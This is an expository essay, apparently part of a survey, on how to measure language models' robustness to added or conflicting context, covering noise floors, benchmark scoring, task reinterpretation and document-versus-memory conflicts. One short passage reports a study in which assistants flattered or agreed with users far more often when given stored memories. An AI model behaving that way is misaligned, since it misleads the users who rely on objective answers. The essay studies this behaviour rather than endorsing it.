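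Some tests compare outputs with each other instead of with an answer key. One of the measures in *SCORE* (2026), a method for evaluating RAG systems, checks whether the answer keeps the same meaning when the question is paraphrased. The tester then needs to know how much two answers would differ even if the question had not been paraphrased.

Requiring identical text is an unworkable test of robustness. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) reports a small experiment in which edits of one or two characters left only 5% of outputs unchanged. To tell whether the edits caused the changes in the other 95%, we would need to know how often the unedited prompt produces the same text twice.

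The noise floor answers that. Choose a distance between texts, from 0 for identical to 1 for nothing in common. Sample several outputs for the original input and several with the added context. Then calculate

floor = average distance between two outputs for the original input

gap = average distance between an output without the context and an output with it

excess = gap − floor

If the context has no effect, outputs with and without it come from the same distribution. Comparing an output with the context to one without it is then the same as comparing two repeats, so the gap equals the floor on average and the excess is about zero.

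Say a model writes three summaries of the bridge report without added context, and the distances between them are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38. The floor is 0.34. It then writes three more with an irrelevant email in the input, and these are the distances between the two groups:

| | With email, 1 | With email, 2 | With email, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without email, 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Without email, 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
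| Without email, 3 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The gap is 0.41, so the excess is 0.07. A tester who skipped the repeats would report a change of 0.41, most of which appears with no email at all. (The nonsense-passage experiments made a similar correction for short answers.)

An excess of 0.07 could also be luck. To check, the tester can pool the six summaries, pick three at random to treat as the originals, recalculate the excess, and repeat this to see how often it is at least 0.07. There are only 20 ways to pick three summaries from six, so even the most extreme result would come up by chance one time in 20, and a serious test needs more samples. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) sets out a general procedure that gives the size of the shift and a p-value, which is the probability of a shift at least that large if the perturbation does nothing.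 The procedure measures distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

Subtracting the floor from the gap can miss a real change. Suppose that without the email, half of the summaries cover only costs and half cover only safety. Two summaries of the same kind are at distance 0 and two of different kinds are at distance 1, so the floor is about 0.5. With the email, every summary covers both subjects and is at distance 0.5 from each of the earlier kinds. The gap is then 0.5 and the excess is zero, even though the model now writes a different kind of summary every time. The tester would detect this by also measuring the average distance among the summaries written with the email, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.

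### What the noise floor misses

An excess well above zero shows that the context changed the output, but the change may be harmless. If the model switches from writing about the bids for the stadium letters to writing about Reggie Jackson, the excess will be large, but every summary may still be in A.

A serious error can also change very little of the text. Suppose a sixty-word summary of the bridge report includes the sentence "The inspectors do not recommend closing the bridge." Deleting "not" moves the summary a distance of only about 0.02 by word count, while ordinary repeats differ by 0.34, yet the summary is no longer in A. Embeddings might do better than word counts, but the 2025 procedure has to assume that distances between embeddings follow people's judgements of similarity, and two summaries that differ by one "not" are similar in nearly every respect.

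Averaging makes this worse. If the email causes the model to drop the "not" in one summary out of twenty, the average distance barely changes, even though the share of outputs in A falls by five percentage points.

The floor also comes from the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. If a model already gets the repair costs wrong in a third of its summaries, those mistakes raise the floor, and the test tolerates more change. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) examines which parts of a text become unstable instead of comparing whole outputs. That could direct a reader to the sentence about closing the bridge, but someone still has to decide whether the new sentence is acceptable.

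### FailSafeQA: a judge and a worst-case score

Other studies try to mark each output as acceptable or not, but rigid matching is a poor way to do this. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that it often exaggerated how sensitive seven models were to the wording of a prompt, because it marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form. When LLMs judged the answers instead, the models appeared more stable, and the LLMs' judgments agreed well with people's.

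*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge in FailSafeQA, a benchmark built from the annual reports of American companies. The benchmark has 220 items, each with a query, a reference answer and the report passages that support the answer. 83% of the queries are questions, and the other 17%, or about 37 items, are requests to write something, such as a blog post.

Each item has five versions, the original and four altered ones. Three alter the query by misspelling it, cutting it down to search terms or putting it in a layperson's words. The fourth keeps the query but fills the document with the kind of errors that scanning produces. Qwen2.5-72B scores each answer from 1 to 6 using the reference answer and the supporting passages, and a score of 4 or more is a pass. The robustness score is the share of items for which the tested model passes all five versions.

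All 24 models scored lower on robustness than on the original queries, by 0.07 to 0.28. Three of them show the range:

| Model | Original version | Worst single version | All five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Kamble and colleagues also report that robustness fell further for text generation than for question answering in every model. They show this in a chart without printing the figures. With about 37 writing tasks, each task is worth about 2.7 percentage points.

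Part of that difference could arise even if the perturbations had no effect, because a model has five chances to fail. Suppose it passes any version of a question 99% of the time and any version of a writing task 95% of the time, and that its failures are independent. It will then pass all five versions of a question 95% of the time (0.99⁵) and all five versions of a writing task 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The apparent loss of robustness is about 4 percentage points for questions and 18 for writing tasks.

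Real failures are not independent, and the table shows how much their overlap varies between models. For o3-mini, the score for all five versions is the same as for the scanned document alone. So it failed almost no items in the other versions that it hadn't also failed with the scanned document, which looks like a real weakness. GPT-4o never lost more than 3 points on a single version but lost 10 on all five together, so its failures were spread over different items. Some of those may be borderline answers that any small change would turn into failures. Kamble and colleagues set the randomness of the models' outputs to zero where they could, but a harmless change in the input can still produce a different text. Scoring five harmless rewordings of each query in the same way would have given a proper baseline.

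The marking scheme allows some variation. An answer with "minor omissions" gets a 4 if all its facts are accurate, and relevant additions can earn a 6. But the scheme has no mark for an accurate text that leaves out a lot of the reference answer, since marks 2 and 3 require inaccuracies and mark 1 is for unrelated answers. A blog post built around different facts from the same annual report therefore has no obvious mark. The judge also can't easily check those facts, because it is given about 1,300 tokens of supporting passages on average, while the tested model was given about 24,600 tokens of the report.

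Kamble and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only items whose answers come from a short passage, which makes A smaller than it would be for most summaries. But rewording a question can enlarge A again. One of their examples turns a question about why revenue rose in 2017 into "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" Many people would read that as a question about profit, and a good answer about profit would fail.

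The judge also adds some noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under two instructions with the same meaning on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. FailSafeQA's judge may well be more consistent, because marking one answer against a reference is probably easier than comparing two answers without one.

Acceptable variation can't explain the whole fall in robustness, though. FailSafeQA also tests models when the document is missing or irrelevant to the query. The model must then decline, so an invented blog post fails even if it is well written. On these tests, o3-mini succeeded on 63% of questions and 27% of writing tasks, and all 24 models did worse on writing tasks than on questions. Writing tasks do seem to make models less reliable, but it is unclear how much of the fall in robustness comes from that and how much comes from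 the scoring.

### LANTERN: a checker that ignores content

In the open-ended part of LANTERN, Kodavali and Singh use a program instead of a judge, and it only checks whether the answer follows the instruction. Their twelve models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, are not penalized for choosing different facts or words, so such variation can't explain the 2.85% average fall, or the fall of about 4% among the Llama models.

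The checker ignores content. One prompt asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without commas, but text on any subject would pass if it had no commas.

The changed prompts set different tasks, so A changes too, and the new task can be easier or even impossible. The changed itinerary prompt bans semicolons, which are much easier to avoid than commas. Another prompt originally requires a response entirely in lowercase, with no capital letters. The changed version still requires all lowercase but bans lowercase letters instead of capitals. No English sentence can meet both requirements, so A is empty, and the checker, which tests for capitals, marks a model wrong for following the first one.

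## When added context changes the task

LANTERN's modified prompts change the task explicitly by rewording the request. Added context can change the task even when the wording of the request stays the same. Suppose a user asks about school buses, then later in the conversation asks for a summary of a report on a bridge closure. "Summarise this report" may now mean something closer to "tell me how this affects the buses".

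If it does, the set of acceptable outputs, A, is no longer the same for both halves of the usual score.

### Why supplied text counts as a hint

People usually have a reason for what they say, and they expect others to have one too. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice turned this into a set of maxims, including that a speaker should stay relevant and give enough information but not too much. A listener who assumes the speaker is following these maxims can infer much that the speaker never said. If a colleague complains about the school buses, then hands over the bridge report and asks for the main points, most people would make sure to mention the detours.

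Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contextualized Evaluations* that people leave things out of their queries to save time or because they aren't sure what they need. Majurski and Matuszek (2026) add in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* that users often assume the model shares their background knowledge and purpose, so they see no need to spell these out. Part of what a user wants may therefore appear only in the context, and a model that ignored the context would serve that user badly.

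Grice's maxims also apply to the reply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember facts about their users, cites them as a reason to keep irrelevant personal information out of an answer. If the user asked about buses only out of curiosity and has since moved on, a summary full of bus detours is a mistake.

### One result, two explanations

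Let t stand for a task that the request might be setting, such as "summarise the report for a general reader" or "summarise it for someone concerned with transport". The probability of an output is then a sum over the possible tasks:

P(output | request, context) = Σ_t P(t | request, context) × P(output | t, request, context)

The first factor is the probability that the model takes the request to mean t. The second is the probability that it produces this output given that interpretation. If context changes the first factor, the model has reinterpreted the task. Distraction occurs when irrelevant context changes the second factor, so that the model carries out the same task differently.

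The formula also works for a single feature of the output, such as whether a summary mentions bus detours. Suppose there are only two readings, general and transport-focused, and detours appear in 10% of general summaries and 90% of transport-focused ones. Without the earlier message about school buses, the model adopts the transport reading one time in ten, so the share of summaries that mention detours is

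0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

With the bus message, the chance of the transport reading rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

Now take a second model, which keeps its original reading. The bus message doesn't change what it thinks the user wants, but talk of buses leaks into its writing, and about 46% of its general summaries now mention detours:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.456 = 0.50

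Both models go from 18% to 50%. The first may have understood its user better, while the second has let stray material into a task that it had understood perfectly well. There are also any number of mixtures in between:

| Chance of the transport reading | Share of general summaries with detours | Share of all summaries with detours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 33% | 50% |
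| 40% | 23% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |

Collecting more summaries would fix the 50% more precisely, but it would not show which row is the right one.

A tester can learn more by reading the summaries than by counting one feature. A transport-focused summary would probably open with the detours and might skip the cracked support, while a general summary that mentions a detour in passing would still include the support. If the summaries fall into two distinct groups, re-interpretation of the task is the more likely explanation.

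It remains a guess because it assumes the tester knows what each reading produces when the context is present. The formula allows the second factor to depend on the context in any way. For example, the model might produce the outputs observed with the bus message in the same proportions whichever task it inferred. The second factor would then be the same for every t, and because the task probabilities add up to 1, they would drop out of the sum. Any split between the readings would fit the data perfectly. To choose between the explanations, the tester needs something besides these outputs, such as a second experiment that states the task explicitly.

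(The formula also doesn't require a model to settle on a task before it starts writing. It describes the model's behaviour, and t may not correspond to any single thing inside the model.)

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, use almost the same formula, but they assume that once the model knows what the user wants, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its response. They therefore omit the context from their second factor, which excludes the possibility that it distracts the model.

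Liu, Zhu and colleagues use the formula to explain a failure that Laban and Hayashi (2025) reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Models did 39% worse on average when users revealed a task bit by bit than when they stated it all at once. Laban and Hayashi attributed this mainly to unreliability, whereas Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute it to models misreading what the user wants. In their tests, GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 with full instructions and 48.5 when it received them in pieces. The score rose to 72.6 when another model first rewrote the conversation as one clear request.

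That recovery doesn't show whether the model had misread the user or been distracted by the conversation. The rewritten request should help in either case, because it clarifies the user's intention and removes the clutter. The experiment also left out summarisation, partly because scores for generated text varied so much that it was hard to tell problems with the conversation from problems with writing.

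*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, IBM, 2026) describes the wider problem of ill-defined tasks, whose goals, constraints or marking criteria are too vague or subjective for any fixed standard to determine success. Scores for such tasks tend to combine different kinds of failure. On tests of complex instructions, for example, Zhou and Shbita find few tools for telling whether a model misread the user's intent, lacked some knowledge, or made small errors that built up.

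They recommend scoring each criterion separately. In one of their examples, models turned a written description into a diagram of who sends what to whom. Changing the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for logic from 67.71 to 80.58, even though its combined score fell. For the bridge report, separate scores for transport and structural findings would show what the bus message had changed. But both models in the worked example would still get the same score for transport.

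### Evidence that context settles readings

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, by Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, showed that language models were already using context to work out the task in 2022. The tasks it tested were far simpler than summaries. The model had to label a sentence X or Y, and each sentence had two features that might decide the label. For instance, "The duck is in the canyon" contains both an animal and an outdoor location. The sentence is clear, and the only doubt is which feature the user cares about.

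With only two labelled examples and an instruction that did not name the category, people and many of the models scored around 50%, which is chance level. When the instruction named the category, people were almost perfect and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close. More labelled examples also helped. With up to 20, text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, though not as well as an ideal reasoner that identifies the task as soon as the examples make that possible.

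In this test, evaluators can often infer the reading from the output because the two tasks give different letters for many sentences. A mention of bus detours is much weaker evidence because it can appear under either reading.

Readers also have expectations about the task before they see any helpful context. In one of the six tasks, the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, and people got this right every time, even with the category hidden. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable. In the bridge example, the 10% chance of a transport reading without the bus message represents such an expectation.

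Training can make models better at picking up such hints. Tamkin and colleagues trained an older model, davinci, on just 272 examples in which the task was ambiguous at first, and it caught up with text-davinci-002 on tasks left out of that training. Similar examples without the ambiguity did not help.

People also disagree about answers when they read the same words differently. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected 1,645 pairs of sentences for a task in which people judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. About a third of the pairs were ambiguous. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" may break bad news or express a worry, and only the first reading contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car."

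Nine people judged each ambiguous pair, and their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers rewrote the sentences to allow only one reading, agreement rose to 0.67. So most of the disagreement came from the different readings. Someone marking the original answers against a key for one reading would have counted that disagreement as error.

A model's own account of which reading it chose is weak evidence about the first factor. In 2023, human judges accepted GPT-4's attempts to spell out the possible readings of ambiguous sentences 32% of the time, compared with 90% for versions written by linguists. FLAN-T5, a Google model, got none right, but it did best on a test that required no explanation. This test measured how well a model that saw only the ambiguous sentence predicted text that would follow from each reading. For 81% of the sentences,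 FLAN-T5 predicted text from the real readings better than text from a decoy. These models are old and the figures are surely out of date, but they show that a model's predictions can reflect several readings even if it can't describe them.

Added context could change what counts as a good answer to many ordinary benchmark queries. Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 queries from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o classify each one, allowing more than one label. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete. It labelled only 2% as ambiguous, meaning that they have several meanings, as "What is a transformer?" does. The bridge request belongs in the open-ended group.

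Three models agreed that 1,881 of the queries needed more context, and Malaviya and colleagues used models to write it, as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one such question is whether the user has high blood pressure, and the answer is yes. They then compared pairs of models with nobody seeing the context, with only the judges seeing it, and with both judges and models seeing it. These are the results for GPT-4o against Gemini-1.5-Flash, with ties left out:

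| Who saw the context | People preferred GPT-4o | People preferred Gemini | LLM judges preferred GPT-4o | LLM judges preferred Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Judges and models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

In the first two rows, the models had seen only the query, so the context could affect only the judging. That was enough to reverse the LLM judges' preference. People barely changed their minds about this pair, but they did about another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of their votes against Llama-3.1-405B fell from 59% to 46%, and ties rose from 4% to 18%. (The human results are rough, since they come from 100 queries per pair.)

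Judges also agreed with each other more when they saw the context. Agreement rose by about 3 to 11 percentage points for the LLM judges and 3 to 9 for people, though the human increase was statistically significant in only one comparison.

In a robustness test, a marker who doesn't know about the school buses may penalise a summary for giving the user what they wanted. A marker who does know may judge the original summary and the one written with added context by different standards. The resulting drop in score would partly reflect that difference.

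Context can also help with questions that have an answer key. Majurski and Matuszek used biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam that experts had matched to published sources. They removed the answers from the source material and had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, use what remained to make each question clearer. GPT-5-mini answered 13.9% of the original questions and 37.2% of the rewritten ones correctly, without seeing the source material either time.

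This result doesn't necessarily show that the model could have answered the original questions if they had been clearer, because the rewriting model also saw the correct answers. A filter removed questions that gave too much away, but a model that has seen the answer can still choose the interpretation that leads to it. Rewriting can also narrow a question considerably. In an example from another dataset, the original question asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulphide crystals, and the new version asks which part of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers operate in.

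The other complication is that, on this part of the exam, rewriting the question was not consistently better than putting the background text in front of the original. Background text can make the question clearer, but it can also supply facts that help answer it. Clarifying the question affects the first factor in the formula and supplying facts affects the second, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show how much each contributed.

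### Would plainly irrelevant text solve the problem?

Testers can avoid this problem by adding only text unrelated to the request, such as the nonsense passages in *The Illusion of Robustness*. The set of acceptable outputs, A, then stays the same, so a drop in the share of acceptable outputs is a real loss in performance. Testers may still not know whether the model misread the task or carried it out badly, but both are failures.

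Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, put the idea formally. If a conversation moves from one task to an unrelated one, a robust model's next response r should be independent of the history h, given the new request u:

r ⊥ h | u

In one test, models summarised news for six rounds before answering questions on abstract algebra. Their accuracy fell by 19% for Llama-2-7B, 23% for Mistral-7B and 8% for GPT-4, relative to their scores without the earlier rounds. It's hard to see how a news summary could change the right answer to an algebra question, so these falls count against the models.

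But the formula applies only when the two tasks are "sufficiently different (as per human understanding of language and tasks)", so people still have to judge which tasks qualify. Gupta and colleagues also tried to explain the size of the falls in performance by how different the tasks were. The length of a typical answer did not predict it, and language models' rankings of the differences correlated with it only weakly.

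For news and algebra, everyone would make the same judgement. For the bus message and the bridge report, the judgement depends on what the user wants, because the message is irrelevant to a general summary but important to one about transport. The tester therefore has to assume which task the user has in mind before calling the message irrelevant. A filter that checks whether the meaning of a question has shifted doesn't help much here, because the wording of the request never changed.

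Researchers who study assistants with long-term memory routinely have to make these judgements. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* grades each stored fact by whether the user would think of it when making the request. A liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather, but it might matter when the user orders dinner. Being vegetarian would always matter for the dinner order. Similarity of topic is not a reliable guide, since *OP-Bench* (2026) found that some memories on the same subject as the query were better left out. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether assistants recall the right fact but use it in the wrong setting.

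Users don't consistently prefer answers that use their personal context. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one using facts about the person and one without those facts. When the model had ordinary instructions about using the facts, people preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9% of the time, and rated the rest about equal. When the instructions pushed the model to use personal facts wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

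The researchers had picked pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. People were also not very consistent, since ten of them judged some pairs again three days later and chose the same side only 68% of the time. Still, a test designer who assumed that using the context was always right, or always wrong, would have disagreed with these users very often. LLM judges would have been a poor substitute for the users, because they favoured the answers with personal facts much more than the users did.

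Tests that add plainly irrelevant text are also a poor guide to how models handle their usual inputs. Extra text in those inputs is more likely to come from the same person's earlier messages, or from a search step that chose it because it resembled the request. A model could do well on a test with irrelevant text by ignoring anything that looks unrelated, but that rule would not help it decide what to do with an email about buses that also mentions the bridge.

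Related or personal material can also do different kinds of damage. Personal material, unlike random letters, can reveal what a user believes. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) measured how often assistants flattered or agreed with users when they should have been objective. The average failure rate was 19.3% without stored memories and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with them.

Another option is to use realistic context but fix the task beforehand. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, did this with 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, databases and the use of software tools. In one example, a user is working out the cost of four bags, which comes to $300. Partway through, the user may ask for clarification, or may suggest buying two bags instead and then reject the idea. The answer is still $300 in both cases. These are the average results for eight models:

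| Form of the request | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.7% |
| Task spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with two clarifying questions added | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change that the user suggests and rejects | 47.4% |

The clarifying questions changed neither the task nor the answer, so the 4.4-point loss they caused looks like distraction. The rejected suggestions caused a larger loss, and 59.6% of the new errors they produced contained the rejected content. In the bags example, that would mean pricing two bags. The models often seem to have interpreted the task as if the suggestion still applied, which would be an unwarranted re-interpretation. But a model might have correctly interpreted the request as four bags and then used the wrong number in the calculation.

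An answer of $150 shows where the error came from, but a summary that mentions bus detours does not, because the detours are in the report and belong in some good general summaries.

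## Which source should the output follow?

Even when a request has only one reading, the context may contradict what the model learned in training, and the request rarely makes clear which the output should follow. For example, suppose a user pastes in the Ebola article with the misprinted year and asks when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine. The article gives 2017, but the correct year is 2019, which is what the model would answer without the article.

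A student doing a reading comprehension exercise should answer 2017. A journalist checking a date wants 2019. They might type exactly the same request.

### Four policies for one question

A system could follow the document, follow its own knowledge, report both answers, or decline to answer. In this made-up test, a model gets the Ebola question and the article 100 times:

| Answer | Times given | Follow the document | Follow own knowledge | Report both | Decline |
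|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2017" | 60 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| "2019" | 20 | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| "2017 according to the article, but it was really 2019" | 15 | depends on the marker | pass | pass | fail |
| "I can't give a reliable date" | 5 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Share that pass | | 60% or 75% | 35% | 15% | 5% |

The outputs are the same in every column. A tester with 2019 in the answer key would report that the article cut accuracy from 100% to 35%, and might well call the model fragile, while a tester who wanted answers from the document would conclude that the model mostly behaved correctly.

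When a source document conflicts with what the model has learned, the best policy depends on the situation. If an employee asks about parental leave, the model should follow the staff handbook over what it has learned about other employers. If the source is a chain email about vaccines, the model's own knowledge is usually the better guide. Reporting both answers helps someone who has to reconcile two records, and declining to answer may be safest when a wrong dose could hurt a patient.

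The answer alone often doesn't show which source the model used. In an example from *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the search step fetches a passage that repeats this common myth. If the model answers yes, it may be following the passage, but if it answers no, it may have either considered the passage and rejected it or ignored it.

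### The same facts in different tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts fixed and changed the task. They started with questions that have conflicting answers in existing datasets, with a supporting passage for each answer. To find out which answer a model already held, they asked it in several wordings whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the other.

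They then paired each question with three kinds of passage: one that supports the model's answer, one that contradicts it plausibly, and one that contradicts it implausibly. In their example, if the model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction would be that the gravity of Mars caused them. An implausible one would be that they came from a dance party.

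The same material went into five tasks, which differ in the answer they call for when a passage contradicts the model:

| Task | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Copy out the sentence that answers the question | the passage's |
| Answer only from the passage | the passage's |
| Answer only from your own knowledge | the model's earlier answer |
| Combine the passage with your own knowledge | both |
| Answer from two retrieved passages that disagree | both |

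In the own-knowledge task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage supported its earlier answer, 33.7% when the passage gave a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% when it gave an implausible one.

The prompt told the model to ignore everything it was given, so a model that switched to the passage's answer broke its instructions. More forceful wording didn't help much. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 18.5% against plausible contradictions when told to "try" to comply and 23.1% when told it must.

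GPT-5.2 also erred in the opposite direction. When it had to answer only from the passage, its score fell by about 31 points if an implausible contradiction replaced the supporting passage. Neither a general habit of deferring to documents nor one of sticking to memory can explain both results.

But "correct" in this task means matching the answer the model gave earlier, so the 33.7% doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 was right about the world. The plausible contradictions come from datasets of real disagreements. One question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. One passage reports that a significant number of residents fish for a living, and the other that many work in fields like IT and medicine. A model that changes its answer from fishing to IT after reading the second passage has failed to follow the prompt, but it hasn't obviously become less accurate. The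 model also had a passage supporting its answer when it scored 89.2%, so that figure doesn't measure its performance without context.

The same change can raise a model's score under one policy and lower it under another. Sun and colleagues made the plausible contradictions more persuasive by adding an explanation. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 47.2% to 57.4% when it had to follow the passage and fell from 48.5% to 28.1% when it had to use its own knowledge.

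Models did poorly when two passages conflicted and they were expected to report both answers. Sun and colleagues scored this task with F1, the combination of precision and recall that Min and colleagues used for ambiguous questions. A model that always gave just one of the two expected answers would score 66.7. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when the contradictory passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible. The prompt asked for an answer that reflected all the passages, including any contradictions, but with the plausible passages Mistral-7B gave exactly the expected pair only 0.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 1.3%.

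### Why older studies disagreed

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tries to reconcile years of contradictory results on whether models follow the passage they are given or the answer they learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent, specially written passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

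Jeripity Venkata puts the difference at 49 points, but that subtracts a 47% rate of keeping the old answer from a 96% rate of adopting the new one. Models that kept their old answers 47% of the time adopted the new ones at most 53% of the time, so the difference is at least 43 points, which is still large. The proposed explanation is that swapping a name leaves a passage that no longer quite makes sense, which makes a model less likely to follow it. This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's own experiments didn't compare good passages with clumsy ones.

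The paper divides conflict experiments into three situations, or regimes, each with its own main influence on the result:

- The model sees only a contradictory document, and the quality of the document matters most.
- The model has already committed itself to an answer, and what matters most is how well it knows the fact.
- The task specifies a source, and the instruction matters most.

Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence in front of each of 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answers in an earlier turn, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that case, Claude adopted the false answer for 71.7% of well-known facts and 95.3% of obscure ones.

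Changing the instruction had a far larger effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models adopted the false answer every time when instructed to use only the document. When instructed to use their own knowledge, they adopted it at rates of 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. Gemini had followed the document almost every time even after committing to an answer, so following the document looks like a default that an instruction can override.

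The models almost always followed a lone false sentence, but this is less alarming given that they answered only 40% to 62% of the 450 questions correctly without any document. If a model would otherwise be guessing, it is quite reasonable for it to use the answer in the document.

GPT-5.5 resisted the document well, whereas GPT-5.2 did badly in *Task Matters*. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, but the tests also differed. Jeripity Venkata warned the model in the prompt that the document might contain errors, and used a document that was a single unsupported sentence. Sun and colleagues used passages with real content and gave no such warning. I would therefore not treat either figure as a fixed property of these models.

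The model can also be instructed to use the context but override anything in it that conflicts with established facts. Chen, Qian and colleagues tested this with Gemini-2.5-Flash on 2,250 questions, using passages altered with another prompt to be misleading. Average accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary RAG instructions and 73.5% with the override instruction. This suggests that some of the original errors arose because the model had no instruction for handling conflicts. But accuracy here means agreement with the truth, so the same change would count as a loss if the model were supposed to follow the document.

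### Zero correct answers out of 147

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory. The model was prompted to answer only from the supplied context, and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". With the normal retrieved passages, it answered 77.6% of questions correctly. With three true but off-topic passages, it seemed to collapse completely, getting none right in 147 runs.

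Irrelevant text lowered the model's score by 77.6 percentage points under the usual scoring method. But in all 147 runs the model replied that it didn't have enough information, as the prompt required. It scored 100% when the scoring method counted declining as correct if the document lacked the answer.

The model did know many of the answers. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it got 83.7% right, more than with retrieval. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's team, the San Francisco 49ers, but declined to do so when the retrieved passages didn't mention it. Fasolino concludes that the model was obeying its instructions, and that seems right. The experiment can't entirely rule out fragility, though, because the passages and the instruction changed together:

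| Instruction | No passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Use your own knowledge | 83.7% correct | not tested |
| Answer only from the context | not applicable | 0% correct, all declined |

Testing the missing combination would show whether the irrelevant passages lower accuracy on their own. If accuracy stayed near 84%, the passages would be harmless and the instruction would explain the zero. If it fell to 40%, the passages would be causing errors that the refusals currently hide.

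The main experiment has the same difficulty. Fasolino altered facts in the retrieved passages, for instance by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid, and counted the model as fooled if it was right before the change but not after. When all three passages contained an alteration, the fooled rate was 72.0%. The model repeated an altered fact in only 15.2% of those runs and declined to answer in 62.9%. Some answers quoted the false fact and then said there wasn't enough information. Most people wouldn't say a model had been fooled when it declined to answer. And if it answered "Madrid", it was following a prompt that forbade it to use anything but the passages.

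These percentages come from one small model and only 37 different questions, so they won't carry over to other systems, but the problem with interpreting them will.

### Irrelevant, misleading and contradictory passages

An off-topic passage contains no answer for a model to follow. A contradictory passage does answer the question, though wrongly, so the user may want the model to follow it. Misleading passages fall between these two because they are closely related to the question but don't answer it.

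Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, study several kinds of misleading passage. Some discuss a related subject, some describe a hypothetical situation, and some mention a wrong answer while denying it or calling it uncertain. To measure how distracting a passage p is for a question q, they ask a model to answer from the passage or decline if it can't, and calculate

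distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | q, p)

This treats every answer as a sign of distraction, even a correct one from memory. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this matters little when they compare passages for the same question, since memory should affect all the scores about equally. However, they also use fixed cut-offs to class passages as hard distractors (above 0.8) or weak ones (below 0.2). If the model can reliably answer a question from memory, a harmless passage could score above 0.8 and be classed as hard.

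Their next test avoided the problem by scoring answers against an answer key. They paired each distracting passage with one that contained the correct answer. Across seven models, the hard distractors lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points and the weak ones by 0.5 to 5.4.

In one case, Falcon-3-3B, a small model, was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage said it was a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Neither passage supports that answer, so it is wrong even for a system that should follow its documents.

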